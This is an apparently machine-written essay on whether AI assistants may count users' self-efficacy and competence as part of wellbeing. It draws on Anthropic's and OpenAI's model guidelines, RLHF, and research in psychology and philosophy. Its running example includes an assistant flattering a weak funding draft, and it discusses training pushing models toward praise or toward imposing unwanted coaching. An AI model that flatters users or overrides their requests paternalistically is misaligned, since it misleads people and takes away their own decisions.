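# Should an AI assistant count a person's self-efficacy as part of their wellbeing?

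## The question and the argument to be tested

A person with two weeks to write a funding application can now hand the job to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant can often write a better application than the person could, but using it may leave them less practised at writing applications, less confident that they could write one, or less attached to the project it describes. The question is whether an assistant that serves its user well may give some weight to the user's competence and sense of authorship (the sense of having made the choices that shaped the work), as well as to the quality of the result.

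Suppose first that the assistant writes the application itself. The applicant pastes in the funder's guidance and a page of notes, and by evening has a draft that answers every criterion. The applicant corrects a name and a date and sends it off. The application is strong and the applicant has most of two weeks free for other things, but may struggle to explain the budget if the funder telephones to ask about it. The applicant will also need the assistant again next year, though this may not be a hardship, since the assistant will probably still be available.

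A coaching assistant would instead ask what the project is for, have the applicant draft the case for it, mark the places where a reviewer would stop following the argument, and hand the draft back. The work would take the full two weeks, and the application would probably be rougher than one the assistant could have written. The applicant would be able to defend every line and would know more about how to write the next application. But they would have given up their evenings, and they might lose the funding because the application was rougher.

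A third assistant praises the applicant's work. The applicant writes a weak draft alone and asks for an opinion, and the assistant says the draft is compelling and ready to send. The applicant now has a weak application, a good mood, and an inflated belief in their own ability, which they may well lose when the funder's letter arrives. On a confidence questionnaire filled in that same afternoon, this applicant might look better off than the other two.

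Writing the application and coaching the applicant are both defensible. Which serves the applicant better depends on facts the request may not include, such as whether they will ever write another application, whether they wanted to learn, and how badly the project needs the money.

### How ratings shape an assistant

Researchers call an assistant "aligned" when its behaviour fits what people want from it, but they disagree about whether that covers the literal instruction, the intention behind it, or the interests of the person who gave it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and an assistant that misses the intention by deleting all the files. The assistant that wrote the funding application did what the applicant intended, so any complaint against it has to be based on the applicant's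 interests, or on wishes the applicant did not mention.

An assistant acquires these habits through training rather than having them programmed in. A language model begins as a system for predicting the next piece of a text, and developers then train it further until it behaves like an assistant. Much of this further training relies on people's ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would pick. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly with the reward model.

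In the usual version the reward model gives each reply *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the developer fits the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)]))

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives A a chance of about 88%. The formula includes the request and the reply but has no term for what happens to the person afterwards. A rater comparing two responses to the applicant's request can see which application reads better, but not whether the applicant will be able to write the next one. A developer can tell raters to consider this, but they would be guessing. Ratings also reflect raters' tastes, so if raters rate praise even slightly higher than it deserves, training pushes the assistant towards praise.

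Claude can also be the judge in this process. Anthropic has it rank possible responses and produce sample conversations for training later versions, using a written constitution that describes what the responses should be like. The constitution's wording can therefore affect the model's behaviour fairly directly, which is a reason to read it more closely than most corporate statements of value.

### The argument in five premises

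The case for counting the applicant's competence rests on five premises.

1. An assistant may give weight to a user's wellbeing, meaning how well the user's life goes for the user, beyond what the request asks for.
2. Self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can do a particular thing) or competence is part of wellbeing, or a cause of it.
3. Assistants affect self-efficacy or competence in ways that the result does not show.
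4. An assistant can give weight to it without wrongful paternalism, that is, without wrongly overriding people's choices for their own good.
5. An assistant, or its developer, can keep track of it without giving the assistant a reason to manipulate the user.

The conclusion is only that an assistant *may* give competence *some* weight. The result could still outweigh competence most of the time, and the assistant would not have to make people as capable or as confident as possible.

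Each premise can fail without the others. If the first is false, the applicant's competence matters only when the applicant asks for help with it, and the other premises make no difference. The second leaves open whether being capable is itself part of a good life or only tends to cause good things. If it is part of a good life, the coached applicant has gained something even if no further application ever comes up. If it only tends to cause good things, such as an income or a project that keeps running while its founder is away, it should count for less wherever those things would happen anyway, and an assistant that is always available may be one way they would happen.

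The third premise depends on evidence. If a good result always meant a more capable person, there would be nothing extra to count, and the assistant could attend to the application alone. The last two premises concern what goes wrong when someone acts on the first three. The fourth is that an assistant that insists on coaching an applicant who just wants the application written has made a decision that was arguably the applicant's. The fifth is that using a score for the applicant's confidence in training creates an incentive to praise, because praise is an easy way to raise the score whether or not the draft is good.

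### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers have already taken positions on the first premise. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and is written chiefly for the model to learn from. In it, Askell and Carlsmith list five things the model should attend to in order to be helpful. The first three are what the person is asking for, the goal behind the request, and the unspoken standards a reply should meet. The fourth is autonomy, which for users means the "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". The fifth is wellbeing, which means giving "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and not only to their immediate interests. They add that this care must not become paternalistic or dishonest.

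The passage on reliance bears most directly on the funding application. Claude should not foster reliance on itself where that is against the person's genuine interest, and Askell and Carlsmith give a test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may have no wish to learn how to write it. Things change, they say, if the person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer from something else that dependence is not in the person's interest. By this standard an applicant who wants the money and has no interest in the craft of applications can have the whole document written, with no lesson attached. An applicant who mentioned last month that they were tired of needing help with these forms has given the assistant a reason to offer something else. (Whether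 anyone can say what a person would endorse on reflection, without guessing, is a difficulty for the fourth premise.)

Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should either help as well as it can or make plain where it is holding back, so it may not quietly write a thin draft in the hope that the applicant will improve it. They also forbid white lies, including those most people think harmless, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, so Claude may not praise a draft it has judged to be weak. They count support for a person's growth among the marks of real care, along with honesty and encouraging human connection, and they list flattery as corrosive.

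### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI began from a more hands-off position. According to its *Introducing the Model Spec*, the default behaviours in the first draft, from May 2024, included "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company wrote that it wanted its models to "empower users to make their own best decisions", which included giving critical feedback where appropriate.

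The version of 27 October 2025 is much more specific. It ranks every instruction by authority. Rules at the "root" level apply whatever anyone says, while even a hint from the context can override a "guideline". One guideline tells the assistant to assume by default that a user's long-term goals "include learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". If a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a resignation letter for tomorrow but has previously said that saving for a house and keeping a stable income were their top priorities. OpenAI approves a reply that raises the conflict before drafting anything and rejects one that just writes the letter.

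Other rules in the same document limit this. At root level, the assistant may pursue only goals that its instructions state or logically require, though it should consider the user's long-term aims. Another root-level section lets the assistant assume by default that people have a weak preference for self-actualisation, but this assumption never overrides instructions. OpenAI thus puts the firm prohibition at the top of its hierarchy and supports the user's growth only through assumptions that the user can overturn.

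A separate root-level section, on real-world ties, covers a more personal kind of dependence. OpenAI added it in the October 2025 revision to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company uses "emotional reliance" for signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life, the trade publication Search Engine Journal reports. Letting ChatGPT write a funding application is very different from that. But one sentence in the section applies more broadly, stating that the assistant should equip people to find their own way in life and leave their decisions to them. The example is a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. In a funding application, the closest thing to such a decision is probably what the project is for and whom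 it should serve, not how to format the budget.

Two of OpenAI's worked examples are even closer to the running case. In one, a user who has been drawing for a while complains of being bad at faces. The approved reply suggests exercises, such as spending a few sessions on eyes alone. The rejected reply tells the user that they are surely better than they think, which OpenAI's comment calls "Overly optimistic, and thus unhelpful", though it might well have raised the user's self-efficacy briefly. In the other example, a developer has set the assistant up as an algebra tutor that must not give away answers, and a pupil orders it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The approved reply continues tutoring. Because a developer's instructions outrank a user's, a university that offered its staff an assistant for grant-writing could have it coach them even if they didn't want coaching.

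OpenAI has continued to revise the document. It lists a December 2025 revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17. It also lists a revision on 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarified how assistants should treat false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### How far the two documents support the first premise

For most requests the two documents lead to the same behaviour, and neither company wants a model that flatters. If the applicant asks only for the application, the assistant should write it well. If the applicant has said they want to get better at writing applications, the assistant should take that into account, but the applicant still decides.

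Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec differ over why competence counts. Under the constitution, it can count because it is good for the person, and the model may act on a reasonable inference that some dependence is not. Under the Model Spec, it counts because the user is presumed to want it. An applicant might come back for help with a tenth application, having called themselves hopeless every time and never mentioned wanting to learn. The constitution lets the model treat this as a question about the person's flourishing. Under the Model Spec, the model can mention that there may be a better route to what the applicant wants, but drops the subject if the applicant brushes it off. The two approaches might look identical in a single conversation, but they would differ in how much a model relies on its own view of what is good for someone who has given it little to go on.

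OpenAI makes a serious argument for the narrower view in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for an enormous number of people who never asked it to. The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to a view of what is good for one applicant.

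The argument is strongest against a model that overrides a clear request, and weaker where the request is open. "Help me with my funding application" could be a request for writing or for coaching. Asking which the person wants is one option, and often the best, but whatever an assistant does by default will reflect some idea of what people want or what is good for them. OpenAI's default assumption that users want to learn and improve themselves is one such idea, and not everyone who is short of time would accept it. The first premise therefore looks safe in a weak form, which is that an assistant may let the user's longer-term good inform what it offers and mentions. The documents cannot establish anything stronger, because a company's permission to its own product does not prove that the permission is justified.

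AI companies can also benefit commercially when users depend on their assistants. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and a user who can no longer write an application alone has a reason to keep paying. OpenAI says it is committed to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Such commitments run against the companies' short-term incentives, so they have some value if the models' behaviour matches them.

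Both companies admit that the models do not always do so. Anthropic warns readers to keep the gap between intention and reality in mind. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right replies in training for reasons nobody intended, and then behave differently elsewhere. For instance, it might learn to coach because raters enjoyed reading coached conversations. In training, this model would be hard to distinguish from one that coached when coaching helped, but it could later give the applicant with two weeks left lessons they neither wanted nor needed.

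## Self-efficacy, competence, autonomy and authorship defined

The second premise is that self-efficacy or competence is part of wellbeing or a cause of it. Psychologists distinguish between self-efficacy and competence, and they use other terms for feeling in control of an action and for feeling that a piece of work is one's own. An applicant can gain one of these while losing another.

### Self-efficacy

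In *Self-efficacy* (1977), the psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain why some treatments for fear work better than others. He proposed that they all work by changing a person's self-efficacy, "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He distinguished this from the belief that the behaviour would produce the outcome. One grant applicant may be sure that a clear budget would impress the funder but doubt that they can write one. Another may write budgets with ease but give up because they think the money only goes to the director's friends. Coaching in budget writing might help the first applicant but wouldn't help the second.

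Self-efficacy in this sense always concerns a particular task. Bandura points out that people's confidence in public speaking varies with the subject, the format and the audience, and he thought it uninformative to talk about self-efficacy in general. Self-efficacy also varies in how difficult a task it covers, how far it extends to other tasks, and how well it survives a setback. When a person uses an AI assistant, the task needs to be specified carefully. In a later definition, which Maddux quotes, Bandura wrote of people's "beliefs in their capabilities to produce desired effects by their own actions". Writing an application and getting an assistant to produce a good one both fit that wording, and a person may be confident about one and very bad at the other.

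Bandura held that people draw this confidence from four sources: their own successes, watching other people succeed, being told they can do it, and the state of their body, since a racing heart feels like a sign of trouble. He thought their own successes count most because they are direct evidence. To learn from someone else's success, people have to assume they are similar enough to that person. Encouragement has no experience behind it, so the first failure can undo it. A racing heart is hard to interpret because it could have several causes.

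His main evidence is an experiment with adults whose fear of snakes was disrupting their lives. One group handled a boa constrictor in stages, with as much help from a therapist as they needed, until they could let it crawl in their laps. Another group watched the therapist do the same things for the same length of time, and a third had no treatment. Participants then marked privately which of 18 tasks they thought they could do. Handling the snake raised self-efficacy more than watching did, and watching raised it more than no treatment. Participants' beliefs about what they could do matched what they then did on 89% of tasks in the group that handled the snake and 86% in the group that watched.

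The belief also predicted performance better than past success did. Everyone who received the hands-on treatment had completed every task during it. A prediction that they would all do so again with an unfamiliar kind of snake was wrong 52% of the time, while a prediction based on who felt fully confident was wrong 24% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well self-efficacy predicts what people can do. Bandura notes that his participants could all make the movements needed to pick up a snake and had some incentive to overcome their fear. He expected people's beliefs about their abilities to match their performance less closely when the demands of a task are unclear. A funding application is that sort of task, especially for someone who has never seen how reviewers score one.

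Bandura also observed that people gain less confidence from a success if they credit it to outside help, which they are more likely to do the more help they had. A winning application that the assistant wrote should therefore do little for the applicant's belief that they could write one. Watching the assistant may not do much either, since people with phobias gained more from seeing someone struggle and succeed than from seeing an expert succeed effortlessly. As for praise, Bandura warned that raising people's expectations without arranging for them to succeed would most likely lead to failures, which would discredit whoever had encouraged them and further lower their confidence.

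But he still let people have help at first. His therapists began with easy tasks, did things jointly with the patient and used protective equipment. They took the help away once the patient could manage, and finally left the patient to practise alone. A coach could do much the same with an application, drafting the first section with the applicant and leaving them to write the last. But the applicant can probably use an assistant for every application, while a patient can't bring a therapist to every encounter with a snake.

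### Competence and autonomy as needs

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, a theory of motivation based on the idea that people have psychological needs. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they name three: competence, relatedness (feeling connected to other people) and autonomy. They claim that everyone needs all three to stay psychologically healthy, even people who don't value them.

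Deci and Ryan's competence need is the need to feel effective in what one does. Bandura values confidence for what it leads people to attempt and persist with, whereas Deci and Ryan hold that feeling competent is satisfying in itself and adds to wellbeing beyond anything it helps a person obtain. Bandura had already objected to an earlier version of this idea, by the psychologist Robert White, because White inferred the motive from the same exploratory behavior it was meant to explain. Deci and Ryan answer this by identifying a need by its effects, so that people should do well when they can satisfy it and badly when they can't. This makes the claim testable, but passing the test would only show that wellbeing depends on feeling competent, not that competence is part of wellbeing.

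Praise satisfies the need for competence only if people feel responsible for having done well. In the studies Deci and Ryan review, positive feedback made people more interested in a task only under that condition. Complimenting the applicant on a draft the assistant wrote should therefore achieve very little, though praise for their own weak draft might work for a while, because they did write it.

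Autonomy, in this theory, means acting in a way one stands behind. Deci and Ryan complain that other psychologists keep confusing it with independence. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) write in *Parent and Teacher Autonomy-Support in Russian and U.S. Adolescents* that autonomy concerns volition, whereas independence concerns not relying on others. An applicant who hands over the whole application because they would rather spend the fortnight running the project is dependent but autonomous. An applicant who refuses all help out of shame at needing it, and works through the guidance alone every night, is independent. But Deci and Ryan would call that applicant's motivation "controlled", because the pressure comes from a rule the person has absorbed without really accepting it.

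Deci and Ryan also discuss an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which people either chose for themselves, had a trusted group they belonged to choose for them, or had a choice imposed by outsiders. Imposed choices motivated people least in both cultural groups studied. American participants did best when they chose for themselves, and Asian participants did best when the trusted group chose. Deci and Ryan interpret both results as examples of autonomy, because people can endorse a choice somebody else made.

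This interpretation is a little convenient. If choosing and not choosing can both count as autonomy, almost any result would fit, unless researchers separately check whether people endorse what they are doing. Some researchers have tried to do this. In *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) treat independence and self-endorsement as separate meanings of autonomy. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) studied 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and found the expected link between autonomy and wellbeing across all four countries. The distinction therefore seems to be more than a way to protect the theory from contrary results.

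### Ownership and the sense of agency

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from Pierce and colleagues (2001), who described three routes to it: controlling the thing, putting oneself into it, and coming to know it intimately. It is close to the sense of authorship, but a person can have one without the other. A ghostwriter may know that they made the choices in a politician's memoir and still not regard the book as theirs. The funding applicant may feel that the project is entirely theirs but that the application describing it is not.

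Chi and colleagues measured authorship, ownership and confidence separately. They had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year. Some participants then wrote three personal goals. The rest received three goals that a language model had drawn from their reflection, and had to retype those goals word for word. People who wrote their own goals rated their authorship at 95 out of 100 on average, against 36 for those who were given goals. Ownership averaged 6.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and confidence in achieving the goals averaged 5.7 against 5.0.

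Because both groups typed out their goals, typing can't explain the gaps. Confidence fell much less than ownership, as one would expect if they are different things. But they are clearly related, since the loss of ownership accounted for the loss of confidence in the researchers' statistical analysis. The participants who received goals couldn't change them, so an applicant who edits and argues with the assistant's draft would probably feel more ownership than they did.

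The sense of agency is more immediate. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, affecting the world. The paper distinguishes this experience from actual control. For example, people bet more on a gamble when they start it themselves, even though the odds are the same, and people using a Ouija board feel less in control of the pointer than they are.

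Coyle and colleagues measured the sense of agency without asking people about it, by using their perception of time. When someone presses a button on purpose and a beep follows, the gap between the press and the beep seems shorter than it was. If a machine moves the person's finger instead, the gap tends to seem longer. Researchers can vary the true gap, ask people to estimate it, and treat a larger underestimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

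In one of their two experiments, Coyle and colleagues used such estimates to study computer assistance that predicts where a user is moving the mouse and speeds the pointer along. Users kept a strong sense of agency up to a certain level of help, but lost a significant part of it beyond that level. We can't assume the same threshold applies to grant-writing, which takes days and consists mostly of deciding what to say. Bergström and colleagues (2022) add that it is unclear whether objective measures like this one and people's own reports concern control in the same sense.

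### Feeling capable and being capable

All of these terms except autonomy describe a belief or a feeling. Capability is what a person can actually do, and the term is unclear unless we specify whether the person has help. In the following table, capability means being able to write a sound application without an assistant.

| | Can write a sound application alone | Cannot yet write one alone |
|---|---|---|
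| **Believes they can** | Someone who has won three grants and expects to manage a fourth | The applicant whose weak draft the assistant praised |
| **Doubts they can** | A coached applicant who wrote a good case and gives the coach all the credit | A first-time applicant who knows that the budget is beyond them |

The grant-winner and the first-time applicant are both well calibrated, meaning their beliefs match their abilities. A questionnaire that measured only confidence would group the grant-winner with the praised applicant. It would also record the first-time applicant's doubt as a problem, although that doubt may be why they ask a colleague to check the figures.

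The second table shows what each of the three responses to the applicant would probably change. These are predictions from the theories, and nobody has measured them all in one study.

| | Assistant writes the application | Assistant coaches the applicant | Assistant praises a weak draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Strong | Probably rougher | Weak |
| **Capability without help** | Little or no gain | Rises | A little practice, no correction |
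| **Self-efficacy for writing alone** | Little change, or a fall | Rises, if the applicant takes some credit | Rises, then falls if the funder says no |
| **Competence need** | Little satisfaction from the writing | Satisfaction, if the work is hard but manageable | Satisfaction until the letter arrives |
| **Autonomy** | Intact, if the applicant wanted this | Intact, if the applicant agreed to it | Feels intact, but the decision to send rests on false advice |
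| **Ownership of the document** | Low | High | High |
| **Sense of agency over the wording** | Low | High | High |

The praised applicant matches the coached one on ownership and the sense of agency, and may also match them on self-efficacy for a few weeks. But the two differ greatly in capability and in the result. The applicant who had the assistant write everything scores low on most of the feelings, but may have acted with complete autonomy and has the best chance of getting the money.

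### Four hard cases

The case of a disabled person with an aide is a good reason not to treat what people do with help as a mere substitute for what they can do alone. Suppose someone needs two hours to get dressed alone and fifteen minutes with the aide, and prefers to spend the difference at work. They choose the clothes and the hour, and the aide does the buttons. An aide who insisted on two hours of practice every morning would increase what the person can do alone but override what they want. If the aide instead did the buttons quickly but also picked the clothes, the person would lose some autonomy, though their capability would be unchanged. Chirkov and Ryan report that people tend to be more willing to depend on those who support their autonomy, which suggests that the second aide would be harder to rely on, even if skilled at the task.

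A surgeon operating with a robot also relies on help, but the ability to work without it may matter a good deal here. The surgeon can be highly capable with the robot, rightly confident of that ability, and fully in control of the instruments, yet still be unable to finish the operation by hand if the robot fails. The patient might need the surgeon to do exactly that. The stakes are lower for the applicant, whose application will be late if the assistant is unavailable on the day of the deadline.

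Managers who delegate a report still decide what it is for, but someone else writes it. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, Bandura (2018) calls getting things done through other people "proxy" agency and lists it alongside individual and collective agency. The manager's self-efficacy is for choosing the right person, briefing them and spotting a bad draft, all skills that can be strong or weak. A manager who reads the draft closely and sends back half of it has shaped the report, but one who signs it unread has only formal control. That manager lacks the intimate knowledge that Pierce and colleagues thought contributed to ownership, and will struggle to answer questions about the report. An applicant who lets the assistant write the application could likewise shape the draft or submit it unread.

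The last case is an experienced grant-writer who wants forty references put into the funder's format and knows they could do it themselves. According to Bandura, success at an easy task gives people no new information about their abilities, so doing the references by hand wouldn't raise the grant-writer's confidence. The assistant should do it for them. A beginner might send the same request, and formatting references isn't worth much of a beginner's time either.

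### What "count self-efficacy" could mean

A developer who told an assistant to count its users' self-efficacy could have at least four goals in mind, which call for different behaviour towards the applicant.

- Raise the applicant's belief that they can write applications, for which praise would be enough, at least for a while.
- Make the belief accurate. With a weak draft this means saying that it is weak, so self-efficacy may go down.
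- Increase what the applicant can do. If that means without help, the assistant should coach. If it means with help, the applicant might do better to spend the two weeks learning how to brief an assistant and catch its mistakes. (Machine-learning researchers have a formal relative of this goal, "empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.)
- Leave the applicant the choices that shape the project. The assistant could do this and still write every sentence, provided it asked what the money was for, set out the alternatives and let the applicant decide between them.

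Satisfying the applicant's need for competence would be a fifth goal. If the applicant is good at running the project rather than writing applications, and enjoys being good at it, the assistant might serve this goal best by taking over the whole application.

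## Whether feeling capable is itself good for a person

To tell which of these goals are worth pursuing for their own sake, we need to know what wellbeing consists in. Philosophers use the word to mean what is good for a person in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth doesn't qualify, because it is valuable only as a means to something else. Self-efficacy might likewise be a cause of wellbeing but not a part of it. We can test this by imagining that the applicant's confidence led to nothing else, including the next grant and the calmer evenings, and asking whether it would still be good for the applicant.

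The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates two questions: which things make up wellbeing, and what makes those things good. Two people might agree that accomplishment belongs in a good life, one because it is enjoyable and the other because it develops abilities central to being human. They would disagree about whether learning to write excellent applications was good for an applicant who hated every minute of it.

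### If wellbeing is pleasure

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure is worth more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. For a hedonist, the belief that one can write a funding application is worth the pleasure it brings and the distress it prevents, whether or not it is true. A capability that nobody notices is worth nothing until it affects how someone feels. For example, the coached applicant who gave the coach all the credit might be relieved to find next year's form unexpectedly easy.

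A hedonist objects to the praised applicant's pleasure only because it won't last. If the funder were short of applicants and funded the weak project anyway, and later reviewers were just as lenient, the hedonist would have no objection. Hedonists can still advise against chasing good feelings directly, but this advice is also about what causes those feelings. People who keep checking how much they are enjoying something find it hard to become absorbed in it, so they may enjoy it more if they think it worthwhile for other reasons.

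### The experience machine

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) quotes a test that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 for the view that only pleasure matters. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. The person in the tank has as strong a sense of achievement as anyone could want, but hasn't written anything. If that person is missing something, then pleasure isn't all that matters, and a false sense of achievement is worth less than a true one.

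Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people, only 16% said they would. But the refusers may have had reasons other than preferring reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of them didn't accept some condition of the thought experiment. For instance, some worried that the machine would break. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a moral concern rather than one about their own good.

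Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the main reason people refuse the experience machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In the paper's alternative story, you learn that you have been in a machine all along. You take a pill that shows you reality, which is much the same but a little duller, and most of your friends don't exist there. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this version.

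Felipe De Brigard tested similar stories in 2010. He found that 87% of participants preferred to stay in the machine when the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain the refusals. The prison result is weak evidence, since someone could value reality highly and still prefer the machine to prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, but each group had only 24 students, and leaving the machine also meant leaving everyone they knew.

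That second problem may be serious. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 58% of 140 American adults said they should stay out of the machine. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own, and only 32% of them said they should stay out. Much of what people want from reality seems to be the company of family and friends.

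Another objection, from Rowland, is that in most of these studies the machine offers a more enjoyable life than reality does, so a person could choose it while believing that reality matters, but less than pleasure. In one of Weijers's stories, a stranger named Boris had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not offering "equally good" as an answer. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A subtler difficulty is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so somebody who was almost sure that only pleasure matters might still choose reality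 for him, in case it matters too.

Shelly Kagan tells a story that doesn't involve the machine and is closer to the case of the praised applicant. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In one version he was right, and in the other they were all pretending for their own gain. Most people judge the second life worse for him, though it felt the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied that moral judgements influence such comparisons, because the real life does more good in the world. Similarly, we may dislike the assistant's dishonesty towards the applicant and mistake this for a judgement about how the applicant's life is going. To remove the dishonesty, suppose the applicant misread a lukewarm comment as praise. Being wrong about one's abilities still seems a little worse than being right and equally pleased, but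 the intuition is weaker.

Status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument, but it can't explain the answers about Boris. The studies give some support to the idea that a true sense of achievement is worth more than an equally pleasant false one, but not to the idea that the false one is worth nothing.

### If wellbeing is getting what one wants

Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they don't feel satisfied or know they have it. An applicant who wants to be able to write applications is therefore better off for having that skill, even if they put their success down to luck. Praise for a weak draft only makes this applicant think they have the skill. An applicant who just wants the money gains nothing from the skill except any money it brings in. Someone might also just want to feel confident, and praise could satisfy that desire,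 though people who want confidence usually want to deserve it.

Not every desire can count equally toward wellbeing. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, with a free and unlimited supply. If wellbeing were the number of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would make a person better off. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. An assistant could similarly leave someone wanting help with every email and then provide it many times a day. Whether that is good for them would depend on whether they want to live that way.

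People may also not know what they are turning down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what it would be like to be a cook or a gardener. An applicant who has never written anything longer than an email might refuse coaching for the same reason. Some theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed. But the encyclopedia points out that, on a desire theory, giving people something they would want if informed but don't want now doesn't benefit them, because it satisfies no desire they actually have.

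A strict desire theory is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test of reliance, which depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. An applicant might not want to learn a skill but would want to after thinking it over. On the strict theory, a lesson does this applicant no good in itself unless they come to want the skill. Anyone who says the lesson benefits them anyway must accept that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

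### Achievement

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Their lists typically include knowledge and friendship, and often achievement. Perfectionists are list theorists who think these things are good because they develop or exercise capacities characteristic of human beings, such as reason. Confidence is an odd candidate for such a list because it can be mistaken. Knowledge of one's own abilities is a better candidate. The first-time applicant who knows that the budget is beyond them has some of this knowledge, which the praised applicant lacks.

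Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the most developed account of why achievement might be on the list of things that are good for a person in themselves. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. The product need not be valuable. Being on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself, but climbing there is still an achievement, unlike arriving by helicopter. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence condition, which Bradford calls "competent causation", excludes flukes such as an archer's bad shot that the wind carries into the bull's-eye.

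Bradford explains why achievement is valuable by adding the will to the perfectionist's list of human capacities. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason. The applicant whose assistant wrote everything got the result without the difficult work, even if the grant is large. The coached applicant has achieved something, whether or not they notice it. Pritchard, in *Achievements, luck and value*, similarly compares getting a dream job through hard work and talent with getting it through nepotism, and considers the first "far more satisfying and worthy". A hedonist could accept that the first is more satisfying, but would have to explain some other way why it is more worthy.

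Effort may be the wrong thing to emphasise. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a violin virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece without much effort, which surely looks like an achievement. Bradford denies that the piece's complexity makes it difficult, since speaking one's native language is extremely complex and also easy. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford concentrates too narrowly on the will, and that an activity can be an achievement by fully exercising any of several human capacities. On this view, an applicant who had an original idea for a project, explained it to an AI assistant in ten minutes and chose well between five drafts might have achieved something without much effort.

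Another objection to Bradford's theory is that it would count washing clothes by hand as an achievement, though nobody has reason to start doing that. The reply is that difficulty is only one good among many, and that more valuable achievements compete for the same hours. So even someone who accepts the whole theory can hand the application to an assistant. If the applicant runs a youth club, the club is probably the better achievement, and writing the application unaided may not be worth the time it takes away from the club.

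### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, are more worried about handing work over. They begin with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became number one. They judge an achievement by the value of what someone produced, how far the person caused it, how much time and effort it took, and whether they did it voluntarily. They allow that some achievements take little effort, as Mozart's operas might have. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three, leaving an "achievement gap" where people used to achieve things at work.

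The size of the gap depends on who directs whom. Danaher and Nyholm think least is lost when people design something and machines carry it out, and more when a machine makes the plan and people follow it, as when an algorithm chooses warehouse workers' routes. An applicant could be in either position, deciding what the project is for and having the assistant write it up, or asking the assistant what funders like and building a project to match. Even an applicant who decides what the project is for may lose something. AlphaGo's designers made and supervised the program, but its winning moves surprised them, and Danaher and Nyholm deny that the designers were responsible for those moves. Similarly, the applicant may have had little to do with the paragraph that convinced the funder.

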